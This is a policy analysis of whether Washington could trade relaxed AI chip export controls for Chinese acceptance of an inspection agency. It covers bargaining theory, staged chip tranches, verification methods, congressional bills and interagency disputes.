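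Mallaby argued in a debate with McGuire that Washington had to choose in 2022 between treating China as the main danger and recruiting it against terrorists and rogue states. He said a government deprived of chips would not help control the spread of AI. McGuire answered that Biden's officials had considered managing the technology jointly with China and thought it much riskier than having a large American lead. He added that the best open-weight models came from China, so slowing Chinese developers would itself limit what terrorists could download.

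The choice has turned out to be less stark than Mallaby suggested, since China agreed to a channel for AI incidents while most of the controls were in force. But that agreement required little of China, and Mallaby could still be right about more demanding ones.

His evidence that China might want a wider agreement comes from an eight-day book tour and about 30 conversations, in which Chinese academics and company leaders brought up AI safety unprompted. The translator of his book warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. The conversations are evidence against the claim that nobody in China cares about safety, but they provide much less evidence about what the government would give up for it.

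Mallaby's argument is also hard to apply to a trade, because the less the controls have achieved, the less Beijing should offer for their removal. Suppose they were half as effective as the earlier example assumed. Washington would then lose 2 by relaxing them, and Beijing would gain 2.5. Exchanging them for the agency would leave Washington 4 better off but Beijing 0.5 worse off, so Beijing would refuse. A trade works only if the controls hurt China enough that it wants them removed but protect the United States little enough that Washington can give them up. Beijing might also value their removal as a gesture, since Mallaby regards the controls as "an act of aggression" and thinks it is hard for China to see them any other way.

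Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, complaining that Anthropic never explained how deeper cooperation on safety would survive the diplomatic consequences of tougher controls. He also thinks that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". The second problem is easier to fix, because Washington could change its language without changing the controls.

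Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has voiced the suspicion Triolo describes. It warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to a September 2026 column in the Jewish World Review. A commentary in China-US Focus says Chinese diplomats tend to see trust as a condition for cooperation, whereas Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust. Officials who suspect the other side's motives are unlikely to let their engineers explain how they test for dangerous abilities.

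Ding argues that tighter controls would undermine cooperation, and that the damage would be greater if chips became useful for verification. A meter built into an American chip can measure only the work that chip does. If the controls drove Chinese laboratories entirely onto Huawei's processors, inspectors would need Chinese manufacturers to build in meters that the US government could trust.

### Keeping chips out of the talks

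MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and compare ways of testing models and reducing risks. Building on Sheehan's idea of "AI safety in parallel", they would have each country adopt safeguards for its own reasons, without waiting for a concession from the other. They would not offer better chips in return for limits on open models, or let Washington use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

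Their model is the 2024 statement in which the US and China affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In their account, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but each had its own reasons for wanting human control. This describes the easy commitments well, but an inspection agreement is harder to reach in the same way because China has no obvious reason of its own to let foreigners into its data centres.

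MacCarthy and Schonander want any wider forum that grows out of the safety talks to remain "rigidly non-regulatory". Their approach could produce better testing and perhaps some trust, but it is not meant to create an agency with powers over its members. They would leave any negotiation about export controls to a separate process, so their advice about the safety talks does not rule out a trade elsewhere.

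In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also wants narrow talks and thinks Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal. He argues that the two countries have more to discuss now than in 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. Experts can compare such work without a deal over chips.

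R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises talking but signing nothing. One reason is that AI has no equivalent of "naval tonnage", the measure governments used to limit warships between the world wars. Chips are an imperfect substitute, since better algorithms can get more from each one. But inspectors can count chips, so the objection applies more strongly to a treaty that limits capability than to one that requires governments to declare their hardware.

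Chatham House argues against using the controls as a bargaining chip because it thinks they are losing their effect. It would add limits on large training runs, restrictions on how people can query advanced models, and checks on cloud customers. But if the controls are losing their effect, Washington has a reason to trade them soon, before Beijing stops wanting relief. If McGuire is right that they will hurt China more each year, Washington could get better terms by waiting, provided it can do without an agreement in the meantime.

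The United States might also offer access to American models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software. None was Chinese, and the company's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Washington could end such access more quickly than it could recover the benefit of exported chips. However, MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo as calling the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

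### Chips that change later bargaining

The strongest objection to a trade is that chips would strengthen China in its next negotiation with the United States. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem with two states that repeatedly divide territory. In each period, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. The more territory a state held in the previous period, the more likely it is to win a war. A state that gives up land therefore has less bargaining power in later rounds.

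Fearon found that the states can still avoid war through a series of small concessions if they can divide the territory finely and each small transfer changes the odds only slightly. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Let *c* be the conceding state's cost of going to war, and *d* the weight it gives each period relative to the one before. The state gives up *c*(1 - *d*)² in the first period. If territory had no effect on military strength, it would give up *c*(1 - *d*). When *d* is 0.9, the state's first concession is a tenth as large if territory affects military strength as it would be otherwise.

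Bargaining can fail when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power. Fearon suggests strategic territory such as the Golan Heights as an example. The state receiving it would like to promise not to exploit the gain, because a war would leave both sides worse off. But once it was stronger, it would have an incentive to break the promise. The other state can foresee this and may prefer to fight now.

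In a negotiation over chips, such a failure would more likely lead to no deal than to war. Limited sales of H200s resemble Fearon's small concessions, because each shipment adds some compute and Washington can decide whether to license the next. Chipmaking equipment is more like the strategic ground, since enough of it could end China's dependence on American suppliers.

The earlier example left out this effect. Suppose that relaxing the controls also shifts 3 points of later advantage from Washington to Beijing.

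| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | +6 | -3 |
| Relaxed controls, immediate effect | -4 | +5 |
| Later advantage | -3 | +3 |
| Whole package | -1 | +5 |

The joint gain is still 4. If Beijing could bind itself to concede 3 points to Washington later, each side would gain 2 and both would accept. But when the concession came due, Beijing would already have the chips and a stronger position, so it would gain by refusing. Washington would expect that and reject the package. Beijing would have to concede more at the start, for instance by accepting inspectors with wider powers.

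Full relaxation fails in this example, but a smaller concession could work. If Washington relaxed 60 per cent of the controls and China's later advantage shrank in proportion, each government would gain 1.8 points. If any relaxation raised that advantage by 6 points, Washington would lose from every version of the deal. A negotiator would need to know whether China's advantage would grow steadily with the number of chips or jump at some threshold.

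Anthropic expects compute to help researchers find better algorithms, and advanced models to help build their successors. An early advantage would then compound, so a limited chip sale would be more likely to have large later effects. Ding expects economies and armed forces to take much longer to absorb new capabilities. If he is right, such a sale would be less likely to change the balance of power before Washington could respond.

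Maximum pressure also creates a commitment problem, this time for the United States. If the controls gave it a two-year lead, Washington could not easily make a credible promise to keep even modest constraints on itself, or to refrain from using its advantage against the Communist Party. Beijing might respond before the gap opened. Brundage and Werner warn that Chinese leaders who saw American AI as a threat to their rule might speed up plans to invade Taiwan, target chokepoints in the chip supply chain or combine their AI companies into one national champion. They recommend reassuring Beijing, but that would require the same kind of promise about what a stronger United States would do later.

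### Concessions before a treaty and within one

Opponents of a trade often combine the claim that Washington should not loosen the controls before China accepts a treaty with the claim that it should not loosen them even as part of one.

The United States has good reason not to loosen the controls first, because Beijing would have no need to make concessions for something it already had. The H200 decision brought no announced Chinese concession, and Mallaby also opposes giving up the controls unilaterally. But a treaty could keep the controls in place until China had admitted inspectors, and license chips only after that, much as NATO kept its medium-range missiles in Europe until the INF Treaty.

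In McGuire's list of options, Washington can apply maximum pressure, wait for a crisis, or loosen the controls, let China catch up and then hope that it complies with an agreement. He rejects the last option, and his objection to hoping for compliance is sound. But it does not apply to licences that depend on inspections, which his list leaves out.

He has separate reasons for keeping chips out of a treaty. One is his argument from Cold War safety cooperation, which is weak when applied to inspections. He also told Mallaby that China might stop keeping its side of a bargain once it had caught up. This is Fearon's problem, and how serious it is depends on which technology Washington sells and how much. His concern is a strong argument against selling chipmaking equipment but a weaker one against selling a limited number of H200s.

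Pressure also works better if Beijing believes that an agreement would bring some relief. If it expects the controls to stay whatever it signs, tightening them gives it another reason to build its own chips and little reason to admit inspectors. McGuire would offer American restraint instead, but the United States might not want to restrain itself much if it were two years ahead. Washington would probably have the most leverage if it kept the controls until there was an agreement and made clear which ones it would then relax.

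## Ways to make the exchange gradual, checked and reversible

Even if Washington kept its controls until Beijing signed an agreement, the commitment problem would remain while the two governments carried it out. The agreement would limit the risk of cheating if the two sides exchanged concessions in small steps and each could take back much of what it had given.

### China as founder or applicant

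Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, set out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, has four phases. The first would create a registry in which each advanced chip has a unique identifier and sellers report every transfer. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. In the second phase, suppliers would record who was responsible for each chip at all times, and auditors would check a random sample. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be held responsible. In the third, exporting countries would require security features in the chips, such as location checks or limits on how fast chips can exchange data. The fourth phase would be the first in which those countries withheld large quantities of chips from states that had not satisfied the agency's safeguards.

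Belfield expects this threat to work because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company that stops buying them soon falls behind. However, the first three phases mainly help the United States and its allies enforce their existing controls, so China would gain nothing from them. A registry of Nvidia's sales would also exclude all chips made by Huawei.

Under this design, China would have to apply to join the agency. Belfield thinks the members would probably be American allies, because of general hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. China could later ask the members to reconsider its exclusion once it met their standards. Belfield argued in 2024 that this was better for China than controls it had no way to get lifted. That argument is weaker now that Washington licenses H200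 chips to Chinese companies without any such agency.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a similar club with a larger reward for joining. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced hardware from non-members. Each government would apply common standards at home, and the organisation's experts and other members would check that it did. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and software.

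O'Keefe left open whether China would be a member, but warned that if China built its own chip industry, the club would be much weaker without it. That gives China a reason to wait, since it could expect better terms as its chip factories improved. The design also works best when private companies build the most advanced AI and governments regulate them in good faith, because a government with its own secret AI project would be policing itself.

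*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, drafts a treaty with China as a founding member. The United States and China would form the first executive council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that does the monitoring. The draft measures computing power against the H100, an older Nvidia chip that calculates about as fast as the H200 but has less memory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Members would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

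The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty's export controls are aimed mainly at countries outside it, so China, as a founder, would not have to earn its chips by good behaviour. But the ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold and below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Extra chips would therefore be useful mostly for running existing models, which makes them a weak incentive to join. Scher and colleagues rely instead on both governments coming to fear superintelligence, and they accept that the political will does not yet exist.

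Scher and colleagues' withdrawal clause would be hard to enforce. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to use its chips freely would be very unlikely to give them up first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and list stronger options, including switches that would let each country shut down the other's clusters, and locating data centres in third countries, which could seize the hardware.

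### What Washington could take back

The forms of access that Washington might offer differ in how much China would keep after a breach.

| Form of access | How Washington could end it | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips | Refuse further licences | Working chips, for years |
| Chips with location checks | Refuse further licences if chips move or stop responding | The same working chips |
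| Chips that need a renewable digital licence | Let the licence lapse | Crippled chips, unless engineers defeat the lock |
| Remote access to data centres abroad | Close the account | Models it has already trained |
| Equipment and know-how | Stop spare parts and servicing | The machines and everything its engineers have learned |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that returns within two milliseconds must come from a chip within about 200 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost at under $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is already developing the technology. In March 2026 the House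 Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported advanced chips.

These checks suit the present controls better than they would suit an agreement with China. They can show that a chip sold to Malaysia has left the country. They can show that a chip meant to stay in Shanghai is still near the city, but not whether the army has started using it. The servers would also have to be in China, and anyone who took control of them could falsify the measurements.

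A digital licence would go further. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. No such system is ready for use on AI chips, and Ansari thinks the political obstacle may be greater than the technical one, because few states would let a foreign government disable their computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a hidden means of remote control, which Nvidia denied. It would be fairer if each government could disable the other's chips, but the United States would then have to let China shut down American data centres.

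Remote access avoids most of these problems, because a cloud company can close an account. The company can also see from its ordinary business records how many chips the customer used, for how long and how they were connected, so it could check much of what the customer was doing without anyone entering China. BIS would have to exempt the agreed sites from its November 2026 rule on remote access.

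But the easier it is for Washington to end the access, the less Beijing should concede for it. Suppose relaxed controls are worth 1 to Beijing in each of five years, for the total of 5 in the earlier example, and that Beijing's whole loss of 3 from the agency comes at the start, because inspectors cannot unlearn where China's data centres are. If, after the first year, there were a 20 per cent chance each year that Washington would end the access for good, the expected benefit would be about 3.4, slightly more than the loss. If the chance were 30 per cent, the benefit would be about 2.8 and Beijing would refuse. The same risk would matter less with exported chips, since those already delivered would keep working.

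Washington could make remote access more valuable to Beijing by giving up some control over it. For instance, a host country such as Singapore could decide whether China had broken the terms before anyone closed an account. Beijing would then have to trust Singapore to resist American pressure.

### A worked schedule

Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, with the two governments exchanging confidential information about data centres before they negotiate limits. They do not tie chip sales to any stage. The schedule below adds that link, using the earlier example. Declarations account for 2 of the agency's value to Washington and -1 of its value to Beijing, and inspections account for 4 and -2. The first tranche of chips is 30 per cent of the full relaxation, and the second is the remaining 70 per cent.

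| Step | Washington's total so far | Beijing's total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. China declares its large data centres | +2 | -1 |
| 2. Washington licenses a first tranche of chips | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 3. China admits inspectors | +4.8 | -1.5 |
| 4. Washington licenses a larger tranche | +2 | +2 |

Beijing would lose most if Washington stopped after the third step, which would leave Beijing 1.5 worse off than with no agreement. That is half of what it would risk by accepting the whole agency before receiving any chips. Washington's main risk comes at the second step, where it would lose 1.2 if the declarations turned out to be false and worthless. This is a reason to keep the first tranche small.

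The fourth step also has a weakness. Once the inspectors were inside, Washington would lose 2.8 by delivering the larger second tranche, and would have no reason to deliver it if it had nothing more to gain from China. Splitting the tranche into ten parts would not solve this if both governments knew which part was the last. Washington would be tempted to withhold the tenth part, so Beijing would have no reason to keep the inspectors until then. Washington would then gain nothing by delivering the ninth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The second tranche should therefore be a continuing supply, with new licences issued for as long as inspections continue and no agreed final delivery.

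The agreement would also need to state when each side could stop. Licences might last 90 days and lapse unless inspectors had entered every site they were entitled to visit. If China kept inspectors out for more than 14 days, Washington would issue no new licences until China let them in. If Washington was more than 30 days late with licences, China could suspend inspections without breaking the agreement. That would give China the kind of protection that the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal gave only to the governments lifting sanctions.

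It matters that the licences would lapse automatically, because if the agency had to vote to stop them, China could block the vote with the veto that Scher and colleagues propose. Small breaches should also have small consequences. If a company could not account for 500 chips, Washington might subtract a few thousand from the next tranche and leave the rest of the agreement unchanged.

All of this works only if no single tranche is decisive. Suppose that relaxing the controls also shifts 3 points of later advantage from Washington to Beijing, as in the earlier discussion of future bargaining power, all of it with the second tranche. Completing the schedule would leave Washington at -1, while stopping after the inspectors had entered would leave it at 4.8, so it would stop. Beijing would foresee this and refuse to admit the inspectors, since admitting them would take it from +0.5 to -1.5.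 The two governments would exchange only declarations and a few chips. Both would be better off than with no exchange, but there would be no inspections.

Smaller tranches help only if the advantage the chips provide can be divided too. Chips accumulate, so if China needed a certain number to train a frontier model at home, even small shipments would eventually add up to it. Washington would want to stop just short of that number but might not know what it was. If full relaxation meant a million H200s, even the first tranche would be 300,000. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could perform 10^27 operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold, in about 40 days. A cautious negotiator would probably start with far fewer.

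### What inspectors could detect

Inspectors can already count chips at a known site, but they can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the conspirators set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore test that the machines work, in addition to reading their labels.

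Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in specific, randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. They propose delivery to American embassies, though in China an office of the agency would be easier to accept. If a company had diverted 1 per cent of its chips, 300 random requests would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip, whether the company had bought 50,000 chips or 500,000. BIS could try this with the H200s it already licenses, without waiting for a treaty. But the method works only for chips on a register, and inspectors would have to watch for replicas.

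Finding sites that China had not declared would be much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can mostly detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (around 10 megawatts) if nobody is hiding them. A site that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a small building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at a hundredth, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

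Koopmanschap and Barten think that with deliberate concealment, nobody could rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the top of that range difficult to hide. They note that the 10,000 figure depends on a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. On the same efficiency assumption as before, a hidden cluster of 10,000 could exceed the MIRI draft's training ceiling of 10^24 operations in little more than a day, and perform about 3 × 10^26 in a year. Inspectors could therefore give Washington little confidence in a ceiling that low, but more in one that only very large sites could break.

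*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for the buildings that house them. For Nvidia's chips, this would mostly mean monitoring TSMC. For Huawei's, inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories in China, which Beijing might guard more closely than its data centres. Inspectors would also have to find existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, and they think around a million might remain unaccounted for after further work.

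In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. An AI agency would similarly need satellite images, sales records, interviews and whistleblower tips as well as site visits.

Even at a declared site, it is hard to tell what the chips are computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how its owner uses it. They would still have to confirm that the evidence matched what the owner declared. Another approach is to rerun part of a declared job and compare the results, but both countries would need a computer they trusted not to leak their secrets. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and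 found that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters built into chips, were the least developed.

For the next few years, the trigger for stopping licences should depend on what inspectors can observe directly, such as whether they can enter a site and whether the expected chips are there. A trigger based on how much training China had done would lead to disputes that nobody could settle.

### Concessions that add less to AI capability

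Washington could also offer concessions that are less risky than ordinary chips, such as chips with slow external connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips that communicate quickly with each other but can send little data outside the group. Such a group could efficiently run models that answer users' questions but would be poorly suited to joining a large training run.

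Unfortunately, Beijing would rather import chips for training, because chips suited mainly to inference would compete with the Huawei products it is trying to promote. The restriction may also become less effective. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) using computers on different continents connected at ordinary internet speeds.

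Shared AI services are another possibility. O'Keefe suggests offering cheap access to advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, and computing capacity reserved for running them. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep what it had received, so the provider should keep the chips and model files under its control. Even then, Chinese developers could use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends offering AI applications partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. Such services could appeal to a country with no strong AI companies, but China already has good models and wants independence, so it would probably value them much less than chips.

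Washington could also take Chinese organisations off the Entity List, though advanced AI chips would still need a licence. Removing a firm with little connection to AI would add almost nothing to China's capability, and BIS could list it again if Beijing broke the agreement. Removing Huawei or SMIC would be a much larger concession, because it could ease their access to foreign parts and tools. If BIS had listed a firm for supplying the army, removing it in exchange for inspections elsewhere would suggest that the original reason had not mattered much.

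Tariff cuts are probably the most practical of these alternatives. They would bring China money, some of which it could spend on AI, but no technology that it could keep after a breach, and Washington could restore the tariffs fairly quickly. Suppose a cut were worth 4 to Beijing, left Washington 2 worse off and had no effect on later bargaining power. Exchanging it for the agency would leave Washington 4 better off and Beijing 1, compared with the 2 Beijing would gain from the chip trade. Beijing can also already get tariff cuts by offering minerals and soybean purchases, which reveal nothing about its data centres, so Washington would have to reserve some tariff relief only for inspections.

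## Who could deliver the American concession

Trump could put most chip concessions into effect without asking Congress, but a later president could withdraw them just as easily. By December 2026 Congress was also close to passing restrictions that would end the president's discretion over exports of some chips and machines.

### What the president can relax alone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export control laws, it has no expiry date. It also exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the public consultation and court review that other American regulators face, so BIS can loosen or tighten a rule quickly. The administration opened H200 sales without new legislation by combining an import tariff with a new licensing rule, as the Congressional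 Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. It could also raise the performance ceiling or promise faster approvals without a new law.

Removing a company from the Entity List takes wider agreement. Commerce leads a committee that includes the State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. Under BIS's published procedure, the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The Defense Department could therefore hold up a removal that the negotiators had promised, unless the president overruled it.

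Congress can ask for information, set conditions or forbid a sale. It already requires annual reports on licence applications involving listed companies, though Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that lawmakers could have requested the same information before. A condition set in 2019 has more force because it prevents Trump from simply offering Beijing Huawei's removal from the Entity List. The commerce secretary must first certify, among other things, that the company has resolved the charges that put it there.

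### The bills in the defence package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a set of bipartisan export control bills in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) anticipated objections from the White House and industry. In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures to the annual defence authorisation bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

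Support for export limits grew in November, when Jensen Huang briefly left Nvidia over a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. US authorities also suspect the executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

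On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills' supporters needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, and when Trump vetoed one in December 2020, it overrode the veto.

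The table includes the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that overlaps with part of the AI Overwatch Act.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on an American offer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access | No Blackwell chips until mid-2028 at the earliest |
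| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips | Little, and the records could help inspectors |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to align their rules | Equipment and servicing become much harder to offer |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad | Permission to rent becomes more valuable |

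The 30-day window may give Congress less power than it appears to. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, but to block one it must pass a resolution, which the president can veto. Trump vetoed three such resolutions in 2019 to protect sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. If the chip provision works the same way, a president could still license H200s even if most of Congress objected. The Blackwell ban would constrain a president more, because opponents would not need to win a vote to stop a sale.

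The remote access bill would fill a gap in the law. The 2018 Act covers exports, and renting a computer abroad is not clearly an export, so BIS's November rule has to work through licences for the chips. A new law could cover the rental itself.

### What a Democratic Congress may change

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but they are unlikely to make a chip concession easier. Before the September summit, Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) places the news conference within the wider argument over chip exports. Warren supports all three bills in the defence package and is in line to chair the Banking Committee, where she is the senior Democrat.

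The change will probably affect oversight more than legislation. Democratic chairs will decide which officials to question and which documents to demand, and could make any secret understanding with Beijing hard to keep. Republicans have already begun this oversight. CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* reports that the committee expects Lutnick to testify on 17 December. Democrats would still need many Republican votes to pass new controls over a veto.

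Some Democrats who dislike allowing chip sales in exchange for a share of the revenue might accept allowing them in exchange for inspections. But none of the bills, as reported, would lift a restriction in return for inspections, so a negotiator would have to ask Congress for that exception.

### The dispute between Bessent and Lutnick

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks with China, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversees the licences. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent asked Lutnick at a White House meeting just after the midterm elections why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and that Lutnick said he would look into it. The Commerce Department denied that this conversation happened. But a week later Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury and three other parts of the government had wanted to list the company for months, adding, "But Commerce has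 the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

The disagreement goes beyond one company. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and much of the National Security Council staff wanted broader limits on China's access to chips. Lutnick wanted a softer approach, reportedly because he feared reviving the trade war. By November, Commerce had gone more than a year without adding a company to the Entity List. Beijing was therefore already getting restraint for which Washington could have tried to get something in return.

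Commerce could delay the others but not stop them. It resisted the remote access rule for some time, according to CNN sources cited in Free Press Journal's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, then issued it on 16 November. Commerce also enforces the rule, so it could still weaken it by enforcing it loosely. Lutnick may not stay long, since senior White House officials were discussing whether to remove him.

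A Chinese negotiator would have reason to discount an offer from Bessent, because another department would have to issue the licences and Lutnick might later offer the same chips without asking for inspections. Only Trump could settle such a conflict, and officials who favour tighter controls don't trust him to demand enough in return. Before the Shenzhen meeting, some of them feared that he would bargain away the new restrictions, though IANS found no proof that he intended to. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to Trump, said the president's belief that he could get "the deal nobody else can get" often impeded him. That distrust gives supporters of the controls a reason to want them written into statute.

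### Companies that want to sell now

Nvidia would gain from relaxed controls whether or not China admitted inspectors, and selling without inspectors would be simpler. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act.

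Nvidia has since become more accommodating. Banks's questions suggest Huang now supports the senator's legislation, and Nvidia announced that specialist cloud firms outside the United States must install software that can track its chips for government audits. It has also told investors to expect no revenue from China. These steps may reflect the scandal and the state of Congress more than a change in what the company wants. Banks still thought Huang "wants to sell more", according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026).

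Cloud and server companies earn money from Chinese customers too. Oracle had a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent. The New York Times reported that when other officials asked Oracle to cancel the deal, Lutnick's deputy objected that this would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes the newspaper's finding that Aivres, the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, had exported more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia. The computers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba.

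American AI developers have a different interest, because Chinese laboratories compete with them for users and for Nvidia's limited output. Anthropic openly favours tighter controls. A developer might still oppose the agency, since its inspectors would also enter American data centres.

Pressure for sales weakens a negotiator because it gives Beijing reason to think the chips may come anyway, and each unconditional sale leaves the negotiator with less to offer. Chinese officials have seen controls loosened before. Over the years, BIS removed many licence requirements for China, partly because the technologies had become widely available and partly because American businesses wanted the market (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

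The same lobbying could help if an agreement were the only way to sell chips to China, because chipmakers would then have a reason to persuade Congress to accept the agency. They would not need to do so if they could get licences from a friendly Commerce secretary.

### What the allies would have to accept

Washington can license Nvidia's chips without any ally's formal consent, even though it relies on Taiwan and South Korea to make them. Taiwan would care because its factories would be supplying a country that threatens to take it by force. In 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that exporters need a licence to supply. South Korea might welcome selling more high-bandwidth memory, but it would have to decide which of its own rules to keep.

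Chipmaking equipment is different, because the Netherlands and Japan control its export under their own laws. Japan has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023, and the Netherlands has required them for many of ASML's less advanced lithography machines since September 2023.

Both governments adopted these rules after American pressure, and their companies lost sales. ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The MATCH Act would tighten the restrictions. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales would be at risk under an earlier version of the bill, which would have banned both sales and servicing. Negotiators later replaced the ban on servicing with a requirement that ASML get American permission.

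If Washington then traded away its own controls, the allies would have reason to feel used. European leaders had a similar complaint in 1982, when Reagan tried to stop their companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, a year after he had lifted the grain embargo. They objected that American farmers were selling to Moscow again, and told the companies to honour their contracts. Reagan withdrew the restrictions within five months.

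Dutch and Japanese resentment would matter most if China broke the agreement. Washington could stop licensing chips immediately, but it would need The Hague and Tokyo to stop equipment sales and servicing, and they might refuse to give up that business a second time. Washington would do better to consult them before making an offer, and to let their companies benefit from any easing of the controls.

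### Which promise Beijing could believe

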